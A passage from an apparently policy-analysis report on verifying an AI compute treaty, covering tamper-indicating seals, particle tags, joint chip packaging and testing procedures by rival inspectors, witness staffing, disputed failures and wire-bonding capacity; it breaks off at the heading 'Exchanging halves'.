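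For a treaty, the short times matter less than the fact that every seal was defeated. A thief in a freight yard may have only a minute, but a host with a sealed module in its own building has years. Still, defeating ordinary seals with simple tools doesn't show that a well-made particle tag could also be defeated. Smartt and colleagues say that the tag has proven resistant to counterfeiting and undetected removal, though they work at the laboratory that invented it and concede that no formal method can put an absolute value on its security. Johnston's *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management* (2001) found that few seals seemed to be designed for disarmament.

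*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a host state can get past most seals, locks and passwords undetected. Before handing over a radiation detector, the inspector feeds it a secret random series of settings and records the output. The inspector repeats the series when the detector comes back, and a changed output suggests tampering. The method detected two kinds of software tampering that the researchers had written themselves. For a chip, the closest equivalent is to repeat the secret scan patterns from the joint test, which is only possible if the parties can reopen the chip's test port.

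Johnston's own solution is an "anti-evidence" seal, which starts with a secret that disappears when the container opens. An ordinary seal has to store evidence of an opening until somebody inspects it, which gives a cheat time to erase that evidence. An anti-evidence seal leaves no such evidence to erase. One prototype sits inside the container and calculates a number that changes over time. Opening the container displays the current number and erases the future ones, so nobody who opens it early can later show the right number. The parts cost under $8. The seal also reveals when an inspector has skipped a check, because inspectors can't report the number without opening the container. Machine Design's *High-Tech Seal Provides Another Level of Security* describes Sandia's SecuritySeal, which instead relies on physical unclonable functions, like the fingerprints inside chips.

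A seal is useful only if inspectors can reach it. Iran has kept IAEA inspectors away from the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported in February that the agency could no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, which it would normally verify every month. More than a year after the strikes, the agency's head told the Security Council that normal inspections had still not resumed, according to RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). If a host expelled inspectors from its data centres, the verification chips could keep sending signed reports, but the inspectors would be less sure each month that nobody had tampered with the chips.

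### What carries over to a chip

A package with 64 leads is perhaps 9 millimetres on a side, while the particle reader photographs a square 15 millimetres on a side. A tag on the chip would have a bit over a third of the usual area. That is probably enough, because software at Sandia found 12,215 features in one picture of a tag, and a chip-sized patch should still give more than 4,000.

Ultrasound suits a chip package less well. Good and colleagues had to return the reader to within half a millimetre of its original position, the version for metal needed a thickness of more than 2 millimetres, and the method uses gel, which is unsuitable for a live circuit board. *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Unique Item Identification* (Good, Tanner and colleagues, 2016) describes a later version meant to make the reader easier to use. Packaging plants already use acoustic microscopes to look for gaps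 under the epoxy, so inspectors might take such an image at the plant, but they could not easily repeat it in a data centre.

**Heat.** The oven that solders a chip to its board typically reaches about 250 °C. *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) reports that Sandia's original resin goes from hard to rubbery at about 50 °C, loses only 0.6 per cent of its weight by 325 °C and decomposes above 400 °C. A tag would probably survive the oven without burning, but it would be soft while the board flexed and cooled, and a flake that tilted by a couple of degrees would disappear from the tag's reflection pattern. A chip in a warm server may also spend years above 50 °C.

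Merkle and colleagues tested the resin on chips and circuit boards at −41 °C, room temperature and 71 °C. They measured the force needed to pull it off, but did not check whether the pattern had changed or cycle the resin between hot and cold. The original mixture held more weakly than versions with fewer flakes. A newer epoxy stuck to circuit board so well that the samples usually broke inside the epoxy before they came loose, as a seal should. The simplest way to avoid the heat of soldering is to apply the tag afterwards and spread it over the chip and the surrounding board, so that it also shows whether anyone has lifted the chip.

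The epoxy moulding compound of a chip package may already provide a usable fingerprint. It contains many tiny silica particles, and their positions near the surface differ from one package to the next. *Plastic-Casting Intrinsic-Surface Unique Identifier (Tag)* (Palm and De Volpi, 1995) describes an earlier arms-control project at Argonne National Laboratory to identify items from plastic casts of their surfaces. A surface fingerprint adds no material to the package, and the epoxy already has to withstand soldering. However, the steel mould also leaves its texture on the surface, and every package from the same cavity shares that texture. Software that matched the mould texture instead of the particles would accept the wrong chip.

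The most relevant measured error rates are for particle tags. *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication* (Gonzales, Wang and colleagues, 2009) reports about 1.2 million comparisons among pictures of 244 tags. Two pictures of the same tag under the same lamp shared 45 per cent of their features on average and never less than 3.28 per cent. No other pair shared more than 0.46 per cent, so any threshold between 0.46 and 3.28 per cent separated the two groups without error. The lowest scores for same-tag, same-lamp pairs came from out-of-focus pictures.

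Those results are less reassuring for a batch of 10,000. The comparisons included only 1,005 genuine matches, and finding no errors among them is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. That could mean 30 false accusations each time inspectors read the whole batch. Readers can also fail to return a result. This happened in 14 per cent of 1,543 trials of Merkle and colleagues' prototype, mostly because the software could not read the printed label. The tag matched in all the other trials. The parties would need to measure the rates of false mismatches and failed readings on their own packages, including many from the same mould cavity, after soldering and after hundreds of cycles between hot and cold.

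A high score also doesn't prove that the whole surface is intact, so the method currently works well as a tag but poorly as a seal. Gonzales and colleagues say that their method cannot detect a change to a small area. A hole 0.3 millimetres wide, the size that Immler and colleagues drilled in their covers, would take up less than 0.1 per cent of the chip's top face, far too little to notice in a score that already varies by several percentage points. The planned remedy was to subtract one picture from the other and look for local differences, but Merkle and colleagues were still working out how to tell a scratch from a cut.

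A fingerprint of the package's exterior also gives no information about the die inside. Inspectors would have to record the fingerprint at the final test, together with the die's public key and an X-ray of the package. On a later visit, they could then confirm that the same die was still in the same package, as long as the fingerprint covered every face through which someone might get in.

A cap seal is checked at a laboratory that belongs to neither the host nor a rival. Two states without such a laboratory would have to rely on readers that one of them had built. This can be awkward, as it was under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, when the equipment stayed between inspections in a building that the host controlled. Photographs make the problem easier than most measurements do, because each side could take its own picture with its own camera, keep its own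 copy of the originals and run its own software, and people could compare a disputed pair by eye. The host would still have to let a rival's camera near its servers, though Smartt and colleagues' handheld reader works from 10 centimetres away and never touches the hardware. In their test, pictures of the same tag shared 8 to 36 per cent of their features and pictures of different tags shared almost none, but they tested only two tags and chose the 5 per cent threshold for a match arbitrarily.

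### Sealing the chip, the tray or the module

Suppose the chips spend two weeks travelling to the circuit-board factory, a week there, and five years in service, with one chip in each finished module. A tray might hold 160 chips, so the batch needs 63 trays. The table is based on one minute to photograph a chip and five minutes to check a seal on a tray or module.

| What carries the seal | Number | Time to read them all once | What it leaves unwatched |
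|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip, marked at the final test | 10,000 | 167 hours | Nothing, if the mark survives soldering; otherwise everything from the oven onwards |
| Each tray | 63 | About 5 hours | The week at the board factory and five years in service |
| Each module | 10,000 | 833 hours | The journey and the board factory |
| Trays, then modules | 10,063 | 838 hours | The board factory |

Labour costs far more than materials. At a dollar each, cap seals for 10,000 modules would cost $10,000, but two examiners who together check 17,000 a year would need about seven months to check them. Sweden's planned spent-fuel repository raises the same problem, because casks would be shipped almost daily for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) calls it an onerous burden for inspectors to fit, check and remove every seal,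 and considers seals that the operator could handle. Inspectors would face the same burden at data centres, since technicians would have to break a seal whenever they repaired a module. Letting the host's staff reseal modules would save inspectors many trips, but a dishonest host could then blame any broken seal on a repair.

Sealing trays is the best value. Each side can put its own seal on every tray or on the box that holds them all, and an $8 anti-evidence seal in each tray would cost about $500 per side. If the parties use adhesive labels, they should photograph each one when they apply it and compare it with the photo on arrival, because *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006) warns that makers and users greatly overestimate how hard seals are to defeat. The same applies to reels.

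Inspectors could check a random sample of modules at each visit. If a host had opened 100 of the 10,000, reading 295 seals would take about 25 hours and give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one opened module, provided the inspector recognises an opened seal. The Los Alamos results cast serious doubt on that, and a state that had learned to defeat one module's seal could probably defeat them all. It would be safer to put two unrelated seals on each module, as the IAEA does with COBRA and the cap.

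The chips are still exposed during the week at the board factory, when workers have to take them out of the trays and no seal can cover them. The parties could repeat the signature check and the X-ray after soldering, or keep someone from each side in the room.

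## How could rival inspectors test and seal chips together?

Keeping someone from each side in the room is an old idea in arms control, where inspectors have to take measuring equipment into buildings whose owners don't trust it. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes how the inspector authenticates the equipment, which means becoming confident enough that its readings are true. The host certifies it, which means making sure that it doesn't reveal secrets. Under an AI treaty, the inspector would authenticate the verification chip and the host would certify it.

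The two sides want nearly the same design. MacArthur and colleagues list principles for each side's job, such as simple circuits, full documentation and few functions, and most appear on both lists. Both sides would ban "black boxes", meaning any part that one of them doesn't fully understand. But they disagree about access. Each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment alone, because whoever does so could also alter it.

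### New START's neutron detectors

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each. Inspectors looked at the front ends of selected missiles, and the host could use a neutron detector to support a declaration that an object there was not nuclear. According to Sandia Lab News, Sandia designed the first version of the equipment in the late 1980s for an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

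The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* gives the rules for detectors supplied by the inspecting side. Before the first inspection that used them, that side had to give the host one of each model, and the host had 30 days to accept or refuse. The inspecting side could then bring up to three sets to each point of entry into the country. The host's experts had eight hours to examine them and could partly take them apart if they damaged nothing and the inspecting side was present. Between inspections, the sets stayed at the point of entry in tamper-proof containers under the inspecting side's locks and seals. Nobody could access them unless both sides were present.

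On arrival, the inspectors picked one set and had four hours to check it. They counted background neutrons twice, then held a small radioactive source against the detector and counted twice more. Each pair of readings had to agree to within 30 per cent, and the detector's sensitivity had to be within 15 per cent of the value on its label. If someone had opened all the containers, the team could use a spare set it had brought. If the containers were intact but nothing worked, the team could also use the spare set once the host had examined it. The inspecting side had to remove the faulty equipment and tell the host what might have gone wrong.

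If the host supplied the detectors, the roles were reversed, and the inspectors could put their own seals on the cases. If the host's detector sets failed in intact containers, the inspection went ahead without them, and the host had to explain the failure and say what it would do about it.

These rules kept either side from being alone with the equipment at the point of entry, and a broken detector did not end an inspection. Authentication of the detector was much weaker. Tests showed that it could count neutrons, but Vavrek and colleagues write that the counter's software was checked little or not at all for tampering. The parties could probably accept this because the measurement was simple and mostly confirmed that nuclear material was absent. A verification chip would report on something much more complicated, and a host cannot open a chip for eight hours and then close it again.

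### Choosing copies at random

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way to avoid the dispute over who examines the equipment last. The two sides develop the equipment together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. Both sides seal any remaining copies, which go into storage. The inspector can take its home copy apart, while the host knows that the copy in use is one it has certified. Both sides then test the inspection copy together and use it.

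An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, is more cautious. In it, they write that people often treat random selection as a panacea when it only moves the problem. The inspector gains time and privacy to examine a copy, but must now be sure that nobody has changed either copy since the choice. Small modules are cheaper to duplicate and easier to take home, but also easier to lose track of.

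Chips suit this method better than radiation detectors do, because a batch already contains thousands of copies and destroying a few hundred costs little. However, chips are small enough for a dishonest worker to hide in one hand, which makes the identity key from wafer probe especially important. The 2012 paper assumes that both states are committed to the agreement, but an AI treaty between rivals would have to allow for a state that is not.

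### Data that the host can read but not forge

Sandia worked on a related problem for a treaty banning nuclear tests. The inspecting state would put instruments on the host's territory and needed to know that the instruments' data were genuine. The host wanted to read everything that left the country, in case the instruments were being used to spy.

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) illustrates the solution with an instrument that adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit message and encrypts the result with a secret key. The host has a different key that can decrypt messages but not create them, so it can confirm that each one contains only what the parties agreed. If the host makes up an encrypted message, it has a one in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros.

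The same paper shows how an instrument could cheat. If two different encrypted messages both decrypt to the same reading, the instrument can send one to mean 0 and the other to mean 1, and the host will see nothing wrong. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Some digital signature schemes can carry much more hidden information, because the signer has to choose a random number for each signature and can use a hidden message in its place. The hidden message can be as long as the open one.

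A verification chip would sign reports, so its host should worry about messages hidden in the signatures. In the schemes that Simmons describes, the receiver needs the secret signing key to read the hidden message, which is another reason for the chip to generate a key that nobody knows. Even then, a rigged chip could keep generating signatures until one happened to start with the bits to be leaked. Ten bits would take about a thousand tries. If the chip signed once a minute and leaked 10 bits each time, leaking a large AI model would take millions of years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take 26 minutes. The parties should therefore choose a signature scheme in which each message has only one valid signature.

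Simmons's 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, links two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. Nobody could then forge data undetectably unless all the parties colluded, and an outside arbiter could be sure which data were genuine. The paper assumes that the instrument is sound and considers only what someone might do to its output, so the abstract's claim that "a complete technical solution is in hand" is true only of the data. The paper does not address the packaging problem, which is whether the instrument itself is sound.

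The approach lasted. A 1996 Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations in the treaty's international monitoring network.

### A rehearsal among friends

In June 2022, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States rehearsed part of a hypothetical nuclear disarmament inspection at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Brotz, Connolly and colleagues (2023) write in *2022 Data Authentication Demonstration* that the rehearsal was meant to find out how the host's certification affects the inspector's ability to trust the data. One of the three countries besides the United States supplied the plant with a monitor that tracks whether an item has stayed in custody.

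The exercise put an inspector's device through certification at a real weapons plant, and most proposals for AI treaties have had no comparable test. But it tested distrust only mildly, because the four countries are friendly and Sandia, an American laboratory, had designed the monitor for an American host. Rivals would not have these advantages. Vavrek and colleagues cite the exercise and still call authentication an open problem.

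### The 2025 proposal for chip production

Aarne and Petrie make a similar proposal for the guarantee processor, in which an international body, the main member states or both would oversee production. Someone other than the manufacturer would test every processor, and chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen test sites. Cameras would run continuously in every facility, with perhaps one person from each major bloc on site at all times. Staff would need background checks for links to intelligence agencies.

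They would also publish the whole oversight process and pay people to find flaws in it. Keeping it secret would help little because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know how the system works anyway. They could invite intelligence agencies to try to cheat and reward any that succeeded. Production would begin with a trial batch.

Aarne and Petrie think these layers are largely independent. An attacker would have to corrupt several machines while overseers watched, steer the altered chips to a corrupt test site, and then hope none were sampled for detailed inspection. They conclude that even an imperfect version of this scheme would probably make production a less attractive target than the finished devices.

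That seems right for a fab and a test site in different countries, but too optimistic if one government has power over both. Random routing also protects better when the parties divide the batch more finely. Suppose one of two test sites is corrupt and a cheat has altered 100 chips. If each chip is routed separately, the chance that all 100 reach the corrupt site is effectively zero. If all 100 sit in one tray and trays are routed whole, the chance is one in two. The proposal also doesn't specify what the witnesses should watch when a die goes into its package.

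### A joint procedure for 10,000 chips

The procedure below is illustrative, and nobody has tried it. It assumes that both sides accept the wafers and have rented a closed room in a packaging plant. It borrows from a US-UK working group on warhead dismantlement. MacDougall, McGee-Hilbert and colleagues describe the group's method as "boundary-based", with a flowchart of each process and the custody measures around it. Here the boundary is the room, and the witnesses' main job is to control what crosses it.

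The batch starts with 11,600 dies. If 5 per cent fail at wafer probe and 2 per cent of the packaged chips fail later, 10,800 good chips remain. Of these, 10,000 go to data centres, each side takes 300 home, and 200 stay in reserve.

1. **Receive the wafers.** One person from each side travels with the wafers from the fab. In the room, both sides read the wafer codes, count the dies and lock the wafers in a cabinet that needs two keys. This should catch a substituted wafer. It depends on two people staying alert for the whole journey.

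2. **Probe the wafers and record identities.** Each die produces its identity key. Each side records the keys on its own equipment, keeps a copy of the register and has a few hundred dies of its choice read again on the other's machine. The register exposes later die swaps, and rejects that someone passes off as good. A dishonest machine could still burn a wrong setting into a die, which the later tests would have to find.

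3. **Watch the assembly.** Two cameras, one from each side, photograph every die after wire bonding and before the epoxy covers it. Software compares the pictures with the agreed drawing. Both sides also take home samples of the lead frames, wire, glue and epoxy, which the agreement on the wafers does not cover. An added component or extra wire should be obvious at this point. A tiny edit to the die would not be, though the die would probably have to leave the room for it.

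4. **X-ray every package.** This catches anything that someone slipped in between the photograph and the moulding press, or hid underneath the die. It shows hardly anything of the circuits.

5. **Test every chip twice.** Each side brings its own tester and its own secret test patterns. Half the trays go to one side's tester first and half to the other's. Both testers check the identity key, run a full scan test and read the chip's permanent settings. A corrupt tester can no longer pass bad chips by itself. But the second tester could change a setting after the first has finished, so one chip in ten, chosen at random, goes back to the first. If someone had altered 100 chips this way, the retests would almost certainly include one. A single altered chip would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping.

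6. **Account for every die.** The totals have to match: 10,000 for data centres, 600 samples, 200 in reserve, 580 rejects from wafer probe and 220 from the later tests make 11,600. Rejects stay in a box with two locks until the parties have settled any disputes, and then both sides watch their destruction. This removes surplus dies from circulation. Fragments are the awkward part, because a die that shatters under the saw is hard to count, so the witnesses should photograph the gap where it was.

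7. **Take samples.** Each side draws its 300 chips by a random method that neither controls, and opens them in its own laboratory. The samples can reveal edited dies and tampering that nobody anticipated. If 100 of the 10,800 chips were bad, one side's sample would have a 94 per cent chance of including at least one. With 10 bad chips, the chance falls to about 25 per cent.

8. **Create the keys.** Each side enters its own release code. The chip closes its test circuits, makes its treaty key and signs a fresh number from each side, and both recorders store the public key. This order rules out copying by earlier workers, but not a flaw in the design or an undeclared port. The keys should count as provisional until both laboratories have reported on their samples.

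9. **Seal the trays.** Each side puts its own seal on every tray and photographs the chips. This protects the journey to the circuit-board factory, where someone has to break the seals.

Both sides attend the final step of this procedure, so neither gets the last private look at a chip. Instead, each side examines its samples privately, as MacArthur and colleagues suggest.

### Time and staff

The table uses assumed speeds for one machine at each stage, which a trial batch would have to confirm.

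| Stage | Parts | Seconds per part | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer probe and register | 11,600 | 5 | 16 |
| Die attachment | 11,020 | 2 | 6 |
| Wire bonding | 11,020 | 10 | 31 |
| Photographs | 11,020 | 5 | 15 |
| X-rays | 11,020 | 10 | 31 |
| Two tests | 11,020 | 20 | 61 |
| Retests | 1,080 | 10 | 3 |
| Key creation | 10,000 | 10 | 28 |

These stages take about 190 hours. Sawing, moulding, oven time and marking might add 50, for a total of 240 hours, or ten days of work around the clock. Doubling that to allow for breakdowns and disputes gives nearly three weeks. A commercial plant would finish much sooner by running the stages in parallel, but running them one at a time lets a small team watch everything.

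Suppose each side needs one person at the machine, one at the door and one with the locked stores at all times. Covering one post all week takes 168 hours, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so each side would need five people per post to allow some slack. With 15 witnesses and five engineers for the testers and records, each side would send 20 people. If they stayed for six weeks, including training and a rehearsal, the two sides together would use 240 person-weeks. At $5,000 per person per week, this would cost $1.2 million, or $120 for each of 10,000 chips, not counting the plant's fee or the equipment.

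Working only eight hours a day would halve the team but extend production to about 12 weeks. It would not save money, and the room would be sealed and empty about three quarters of the time. Seals did badly in the Los Alamos tests, so the larger team is the better choice.

The laboratories would add about six weeks if each side had ten microscopes.

### Machines and witnesses

The parties would have two testers but probably only one wire bonder, one press and one X-ray machine. The X-ray machine matters most, because its software could be altered to show a stored picture of a good chip whenever it scanned a bad one.

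Each side could check for this by secretly adding dummy chips with known faults, such as an extra wire. Such blind tests are very hard to arrange in warhead inspections. MacArthur and colleagues point out that the test objects would be kilograms of nuclear material in the host's own building, so the host would know which one was inside the machine. A dummy chip, by contrast, costs a few dollars and fits in a tray with real ones. If the X-ray station flagged 20 dummies out of 20, the parties could be 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 86 per cent of faults of that type. Each side would seal a list of its dummies in an envelope beforehand, so that the parties could still reconcile the count of dies at the end.

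The host has more reason to worry about test programs than the inspector does, because an inspector's secret test patterns might do something other than testing, such as setting a fuse. Each side could record everything the other's tester sends to the chips, then replay it on a simulation of the design once the patterns no longer need to be secret. Keys are created after testing, so delaying a few days for this check would do no harm.

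The dummies would also test whether the witnesses are paying attention. Watching a bonding machine weld 700,000 wires is dull, and by the second week people will miss things. So cameras should do the close monitoring, while the witnesses guard the door and stores and change posts every couple of hours.

A bribed witness is harder to deal with. Aarne and Petrie suggest one person per bloc, which makes that person a single point of failure. Suppose a cheat has bribed a fifth of one side's witnesses. If posts are assigned by lot each morning, a lone witness will be corrupt 20 per cent of the time, but both members of a pair will be corrupt only about 4 per cent of the time. Pairs would add about 75 per cent to the labour bill, but that is still less than $1 million. The background checks in the 2025 proposal make sense for the plant's own workers but are irrelevant for the witnesses, because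 everyone knows which government sent them.

Secrets are a smaller problem in the plant than they would be at a warhead site. Both sides would have access to the chip's design, the host's AI models would be elsewhere, and packaging a chip with 64 wires involves few valuable recipes. The plant would mainly want to hide its other customers' products, so the parties should rent a closed room. The host's secrets become a concern later, when a chip fails in a data centre.

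### Disputed failures

Either side could cheat by making chips fail. A host might break a chip to stop it reporting, and an inspector might plant chips that fail early and take the host's AI hardware offline. Most failures will be innocent, so the parties need rules that don't treat each one as evidence of cheating. New START's rules are a good model because they distinguished a detector that failed in an intact container from one whose container someone had opened.

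In the plant, a chip that fails both testers is rejected. If a chip passes one and fails the other, the witnesses could run a few reference chips, which both sides have already accepted, through both testers to see whether either tester has drifted. The disputed chip is rejected either way, since a replacement is cheap.

An unusually high number of failures can also be a warning. At a failure rate of 2 per cent, the parties expect about 220 failures after packaging, and chance alone would rarely push the number above 265. A higher number should stop the line and start a joint investigation, but it would not prove sabotage, because real faults tend to come in clusters, for instance from one bad mix of epoxy. The parties must agree on the limit before they start, when neither knows which side it will favour.

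After deployment, where chips fail matters more than how many fail. Suppose the 10,000 chips monitor 100 clusters, with 100 chips in each, and one chip in 1,000 fails each year. The parties should then expect about 10 failures a year. By chance alone, at least one cluster would have two or more failures in about 37 per cent of years, but three or more in only about 1.5 per cent. Three failures in one cluster would therefore be a reasonable trigger for an inspection.

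A failed chip cannot go to both sides' laboratories. The two sides should X-ray it together first, then take it apart in one place with both present, because a side that examined it alone could destroy or fabricate evidence.

### Repairs

Other parts of the sealed modules will fail more often than the verification chips. If these failures affect 1 per cent of the modules each year, they will require 100 repairs, and chip failures will add about 10, for a total of roughly nine a month. Two inspectors could watch a month's repairs in one visit, but the host would not want its hardware to sit idle until they came.

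Under New START, detectors were stored under seal near where inspectors would need them, and the parties to an AI treaty could store the 200 reserve chips the same way. Both sides would have to be present to open the store and to create a new chip's key, so each would need someone stationed nearby. The inspector's staff would get close to the host's servers, so the host could reasonably insist on escorts, covered screens and a ban on private cameras.

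Some repairs will be too urgent to wait for inspectors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that devices log when they are switched off and on, and that owners explain any gaps when inspectors ask. They would also allow tamper-resistant cameras over installed clusters, as long as the video reveals nothing about what is being computed. A chip's own log is weak evidence if someone has replaced the chip, but the cameras would help show who opened a module and for how long.

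A sensible rule would let a chip stay in service if both sides watched the whole repair. If the host opened the module alone, the chip would leave the register and go to a laboratory, and the module would get a new chip. About 50 chips would fail on their own over five years, leaving 150 reserve chips, or 30 a year, for repairs that the inspector's side did not watch. A host that used them faster would have to keep the affected hardware switched off until the parties made another batch.

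## Could each party package its own verification chips?

It would be simpler for each state to package verification chips in its own plant than to use the joint procedure, which would put about 40 people from two rival governments in one rented room. But the other side would also have to trust that plant. A great many countries could package a chip with 64 wires, since wire bonding dates from 1957 and 75 to 80 per cent of packages still use it, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Technology Advances, Shortages Seen For Wire Bonders* (2022).

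### How wire bonding works

Most bonding machines are ball bonders. The wire runs through a hollow tool called a capillary, and a spark melts the tip of the wire into a ball. The machine presses the ball onto a pad on the die, using ultrasound and usually heat, until the two metals join. The capillary then carries the wire in a small loop to the package lead, presses it down and breaks it off. Wedge bonders press the side of the wire down without forming a ball, and can attach aluminium wire at room temperature.

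A technician programs the position of each wire once, and the machine then uses its camera to line up every new die. The skill is in choosing the force, heat and ultrasound, because a weak weld lifts off and a heavy one can crack the pad. Pull tests on sample parts show whether the settings are right. *LDMX* (2025), a design report for a dark-matter experiment, names a machine made for these tests.

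The industry mostly changed from gold wire to copper because gold prices rose 478 per cent between 2001 and 2011, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Wirebonding is here to stay*. The parties to a treaty have little reason to do the same, because the 10,000 verification chips need only about 8 grams of gold if each wire is 2 millimetres long and 20 micrometres thick. At the article's price of $2,100 an ounce, this gold costs about $500, and at three times that price it would cost only 16 cents a chip. Gold also avoids the corrosion that chlorine in some moulding compounds causes in copper, and it shows up more clearly on an X-ray.

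### Time and money for 10,000 chips

The batch has 640,000 wires. One bonder listed in the University of Waterloo's *Automatic Wire Bonders* makes up to 17 wires a second and would need about ten and a half hours. A machine at C2MI, a Canadian packaging centre, takes 65 milliseconds per wire, or about 12 hours for the batch. A slower wedge bonder, ASMPT's *AB550 Automatic Wire Bonder*, makes nine wires a second and would take about 20 hours.

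These are ratings, and research laboratories work far more slowly. At the *LDMX* laboratory's rate of 1,368 wires in about 15 minutes, the batch would take 117 hours. *Assembly development for the Simons Observatory focal plane readout module* (2022) reports roughly 20 hours for 8,000 wires, including repairs, and at that rate the batch would take 67 days. However, that module mixes several kinds of connection, and the team expected to get faster.

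Packaging and testing the chips would take roughly five days of continuous work at the speeds assumed for the joint procedure: 6 hours for die attachment, 31 for wire bonding, 31 for one full round of tests, and about 50 for sawing, moulding, curing and marking. The total would be roughly nine days if the bonding went at the *LDMX* pace.

Yield depends heavily on weld quality, because each chip has 64 wires and one bad wire ruins it. If one wire in 10,000 fails, about 0.6 per cent of chips are lost. If one in 1,000 fails, the loss is about 6 per cent, and the plant needs more than 600 extra dies. A laboratory would repair the broken wires, but a treaty plant should scrap those chips, because repairs would give someone a reason to handle a bare die alone and would make odd-looking wires seem normal.

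None of this is expensive. MarketPublishers, a seller of market research, estimates the average price of a new bonder at $210,000, or $21 a chip if a state bought one only for this batch. That figure is rough because it comes from a sales summary. Renting costs much less. The University of Arkansas' *Assembly Equipment* lists a bonder at $20 an hour for academics, and the University of Waterloo's *Lab fees* lists gold bonding with staff help at $52.50 to $210 an hour. At the top rate, 117 hours would cost less than $25,000. A state would still want its own machine in a locked room, and the testers and the X-ray machine would probably cost more than the bonder.

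Few suppliers make wire bonders. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Kulicke & Soffa had over 60 per cent of the market in 2022 and ASM Pacific (now ASMPT) had over 20 per cent. Buyers were then waiting six or seven months for delivery. If a rival altered a bonder's software, the machine could still only place wires or damage pads, and photographs would show most of that. A state could also run a batch this small on an old machine with no network connection.

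### Who can do it

Many countries have wire bonders even outside their commercial packaging plants. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University's *FK Delvotec 5630 semi automatic wire bonder system* bonds 30 wires a minute. OIST, a research institute in Japan, has a *Ball/Wedge Wire Bonder*, and Koç University in Turkey has bonders for aluminium, gold, copper and silver wire. These machines are better suited to experiments than to a batch of 10,000 chips, but people who can use them can learn to run faster ones.

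Laboratories in rival countries can do this work to a shared specification, as they do for CMS, a large particle detector at CERN, near Geneva. CMS is getting a new component made of about 27,000 silicon modules, according to *Status and Plans for the CMS High Granularity Calorimeter Upgrade Project* (2021). Each module has a sensor wired to a circuit board. Six centres share the assembly: three American universities, the Institute of High Energy Physics (IHEP) in Beijing, National Taiwan University and the Tata Institute in India. IHEP (2025) expects to make about 5,000 modules, spending 30 minutes bonding each one, and to reach 16 a day.

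The CMS project's schedule is less encouraging. In 2021 the project planned to start production in 2022. Beijing had qualified as an assembly centre by then, but it began mass production only in September 2025, using the final version of the circuit board. The delay probably had more to do with the board than with the bonding. A treaty chip could be delayed in the same way, because no plant can finish its trial batches until the design stops changing. Treaty parties would also have to consider whether another party's plant was sabotaging its modules, which the CMS centres do not.

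### What a wire-bonded chip can carry

Sixty-four wires is an ordinary number for a chip package, since a common type has 50 to 80 and the largest wire-bonded packages have more than 2,000. Sixteen pads on each side, spaced 100 micrometres apart, fit along the edges of a die 2 millimetres wide. Current machines routinely bond pads 40 to 45 micrometres apart, so old equipment could bond these.

Thin wires can also supply enough power for a security chip. Each wire can safely carry a few tenths of an ampere, so a chip that uses half a watt at 1 volt needs only a few supply wires. An AI accelerator that uses 1,000 watts at a little under 1 volt draws more than 1,000 amperes, which would take thousands of wires.

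The main limit of wire bonding is speed, because each wire acts as a small inductor and distorts fast signals. A chip that signs a 256-bit hash every millisecond receives only 256 kilobits a second, which one wire can carry. But the network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose would hash everything that enters or leaves a data centre. If a pair of wires can carry 5 gigabits a second, a single 400-gigabit link needs 80 pairs in each direction, far more than the package has. The small chip could recheck a random 1 per cent of the hashes, but a faster chip would have to select that traffic, and somebody would have to trust the faster chip. Wire bonding therefore suits a signing chip, or a monitor for slow sensors such as power meters, much better than a network tap.

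### Who gains from packaging at home

The host and the inspector both rely on a verification chip, so packaging it in one party's country reassures that party and worries the other. *US Microelectronics Packaging Ecosystem* notes that most outsourced packaging plants are outside the United States, which is the starting point of the American argument for domestic packaging. That argument works for a chip in an American fighter jet, because the country that packages the chip is also the one that relies on it.

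Under the stricter standard in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a state always distrusts a processor that it did not both fabricate and assemble at home, even if it has inspected the processor. Domestic packaging is therefore not enough if the wafers came from a rival's fab. It helps only a state that has accepted the wafers, as both sides are assumed to have done here.

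Packaging at home, unlike packaging in the joint room, would also leave each state alone with thousands of bare genuine dies at the stage when they are easiest to edit. Each state could also keep rejects to practise on. Both sides would at least have to record every die's identity key before they divided the wafers.

The table compares four ways to divide the work. It assumes that both sides have recorded those keys.

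| Who packages | What a host needs in order to forge reports | What an inspector needs in order to steal data |
|---|---|---|
| The host | Altered chips from its own plant | Access to the host's plant or data centre |
| The inspector | A way to tamper with finished chips | Altered chips from its own plant, and a way to get the data out |
| Each packages half, exchanged at random | Its own chips in every position that watches the hidden work | One altered chip beside the right model, and a way to get the data out |
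| Both, and the chips must agree | A way to tamper with the inspector's chip | A way past the host's chip |

If only one side can package the chips, the inspector is the better choice. A host that receives a chip it doesn't trust can shield it, read every message it sends, and arrange its hardware so that a failed chip doesn't stop the AI chips beside it. An inspector that receives reports from a chip the host packaged has fewer ways to protect itself, because a well-forged report looks the same as a true one. Each state would be both a host and an inspector, so each would package the chips for the other's data centres.

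### Exchanging halves

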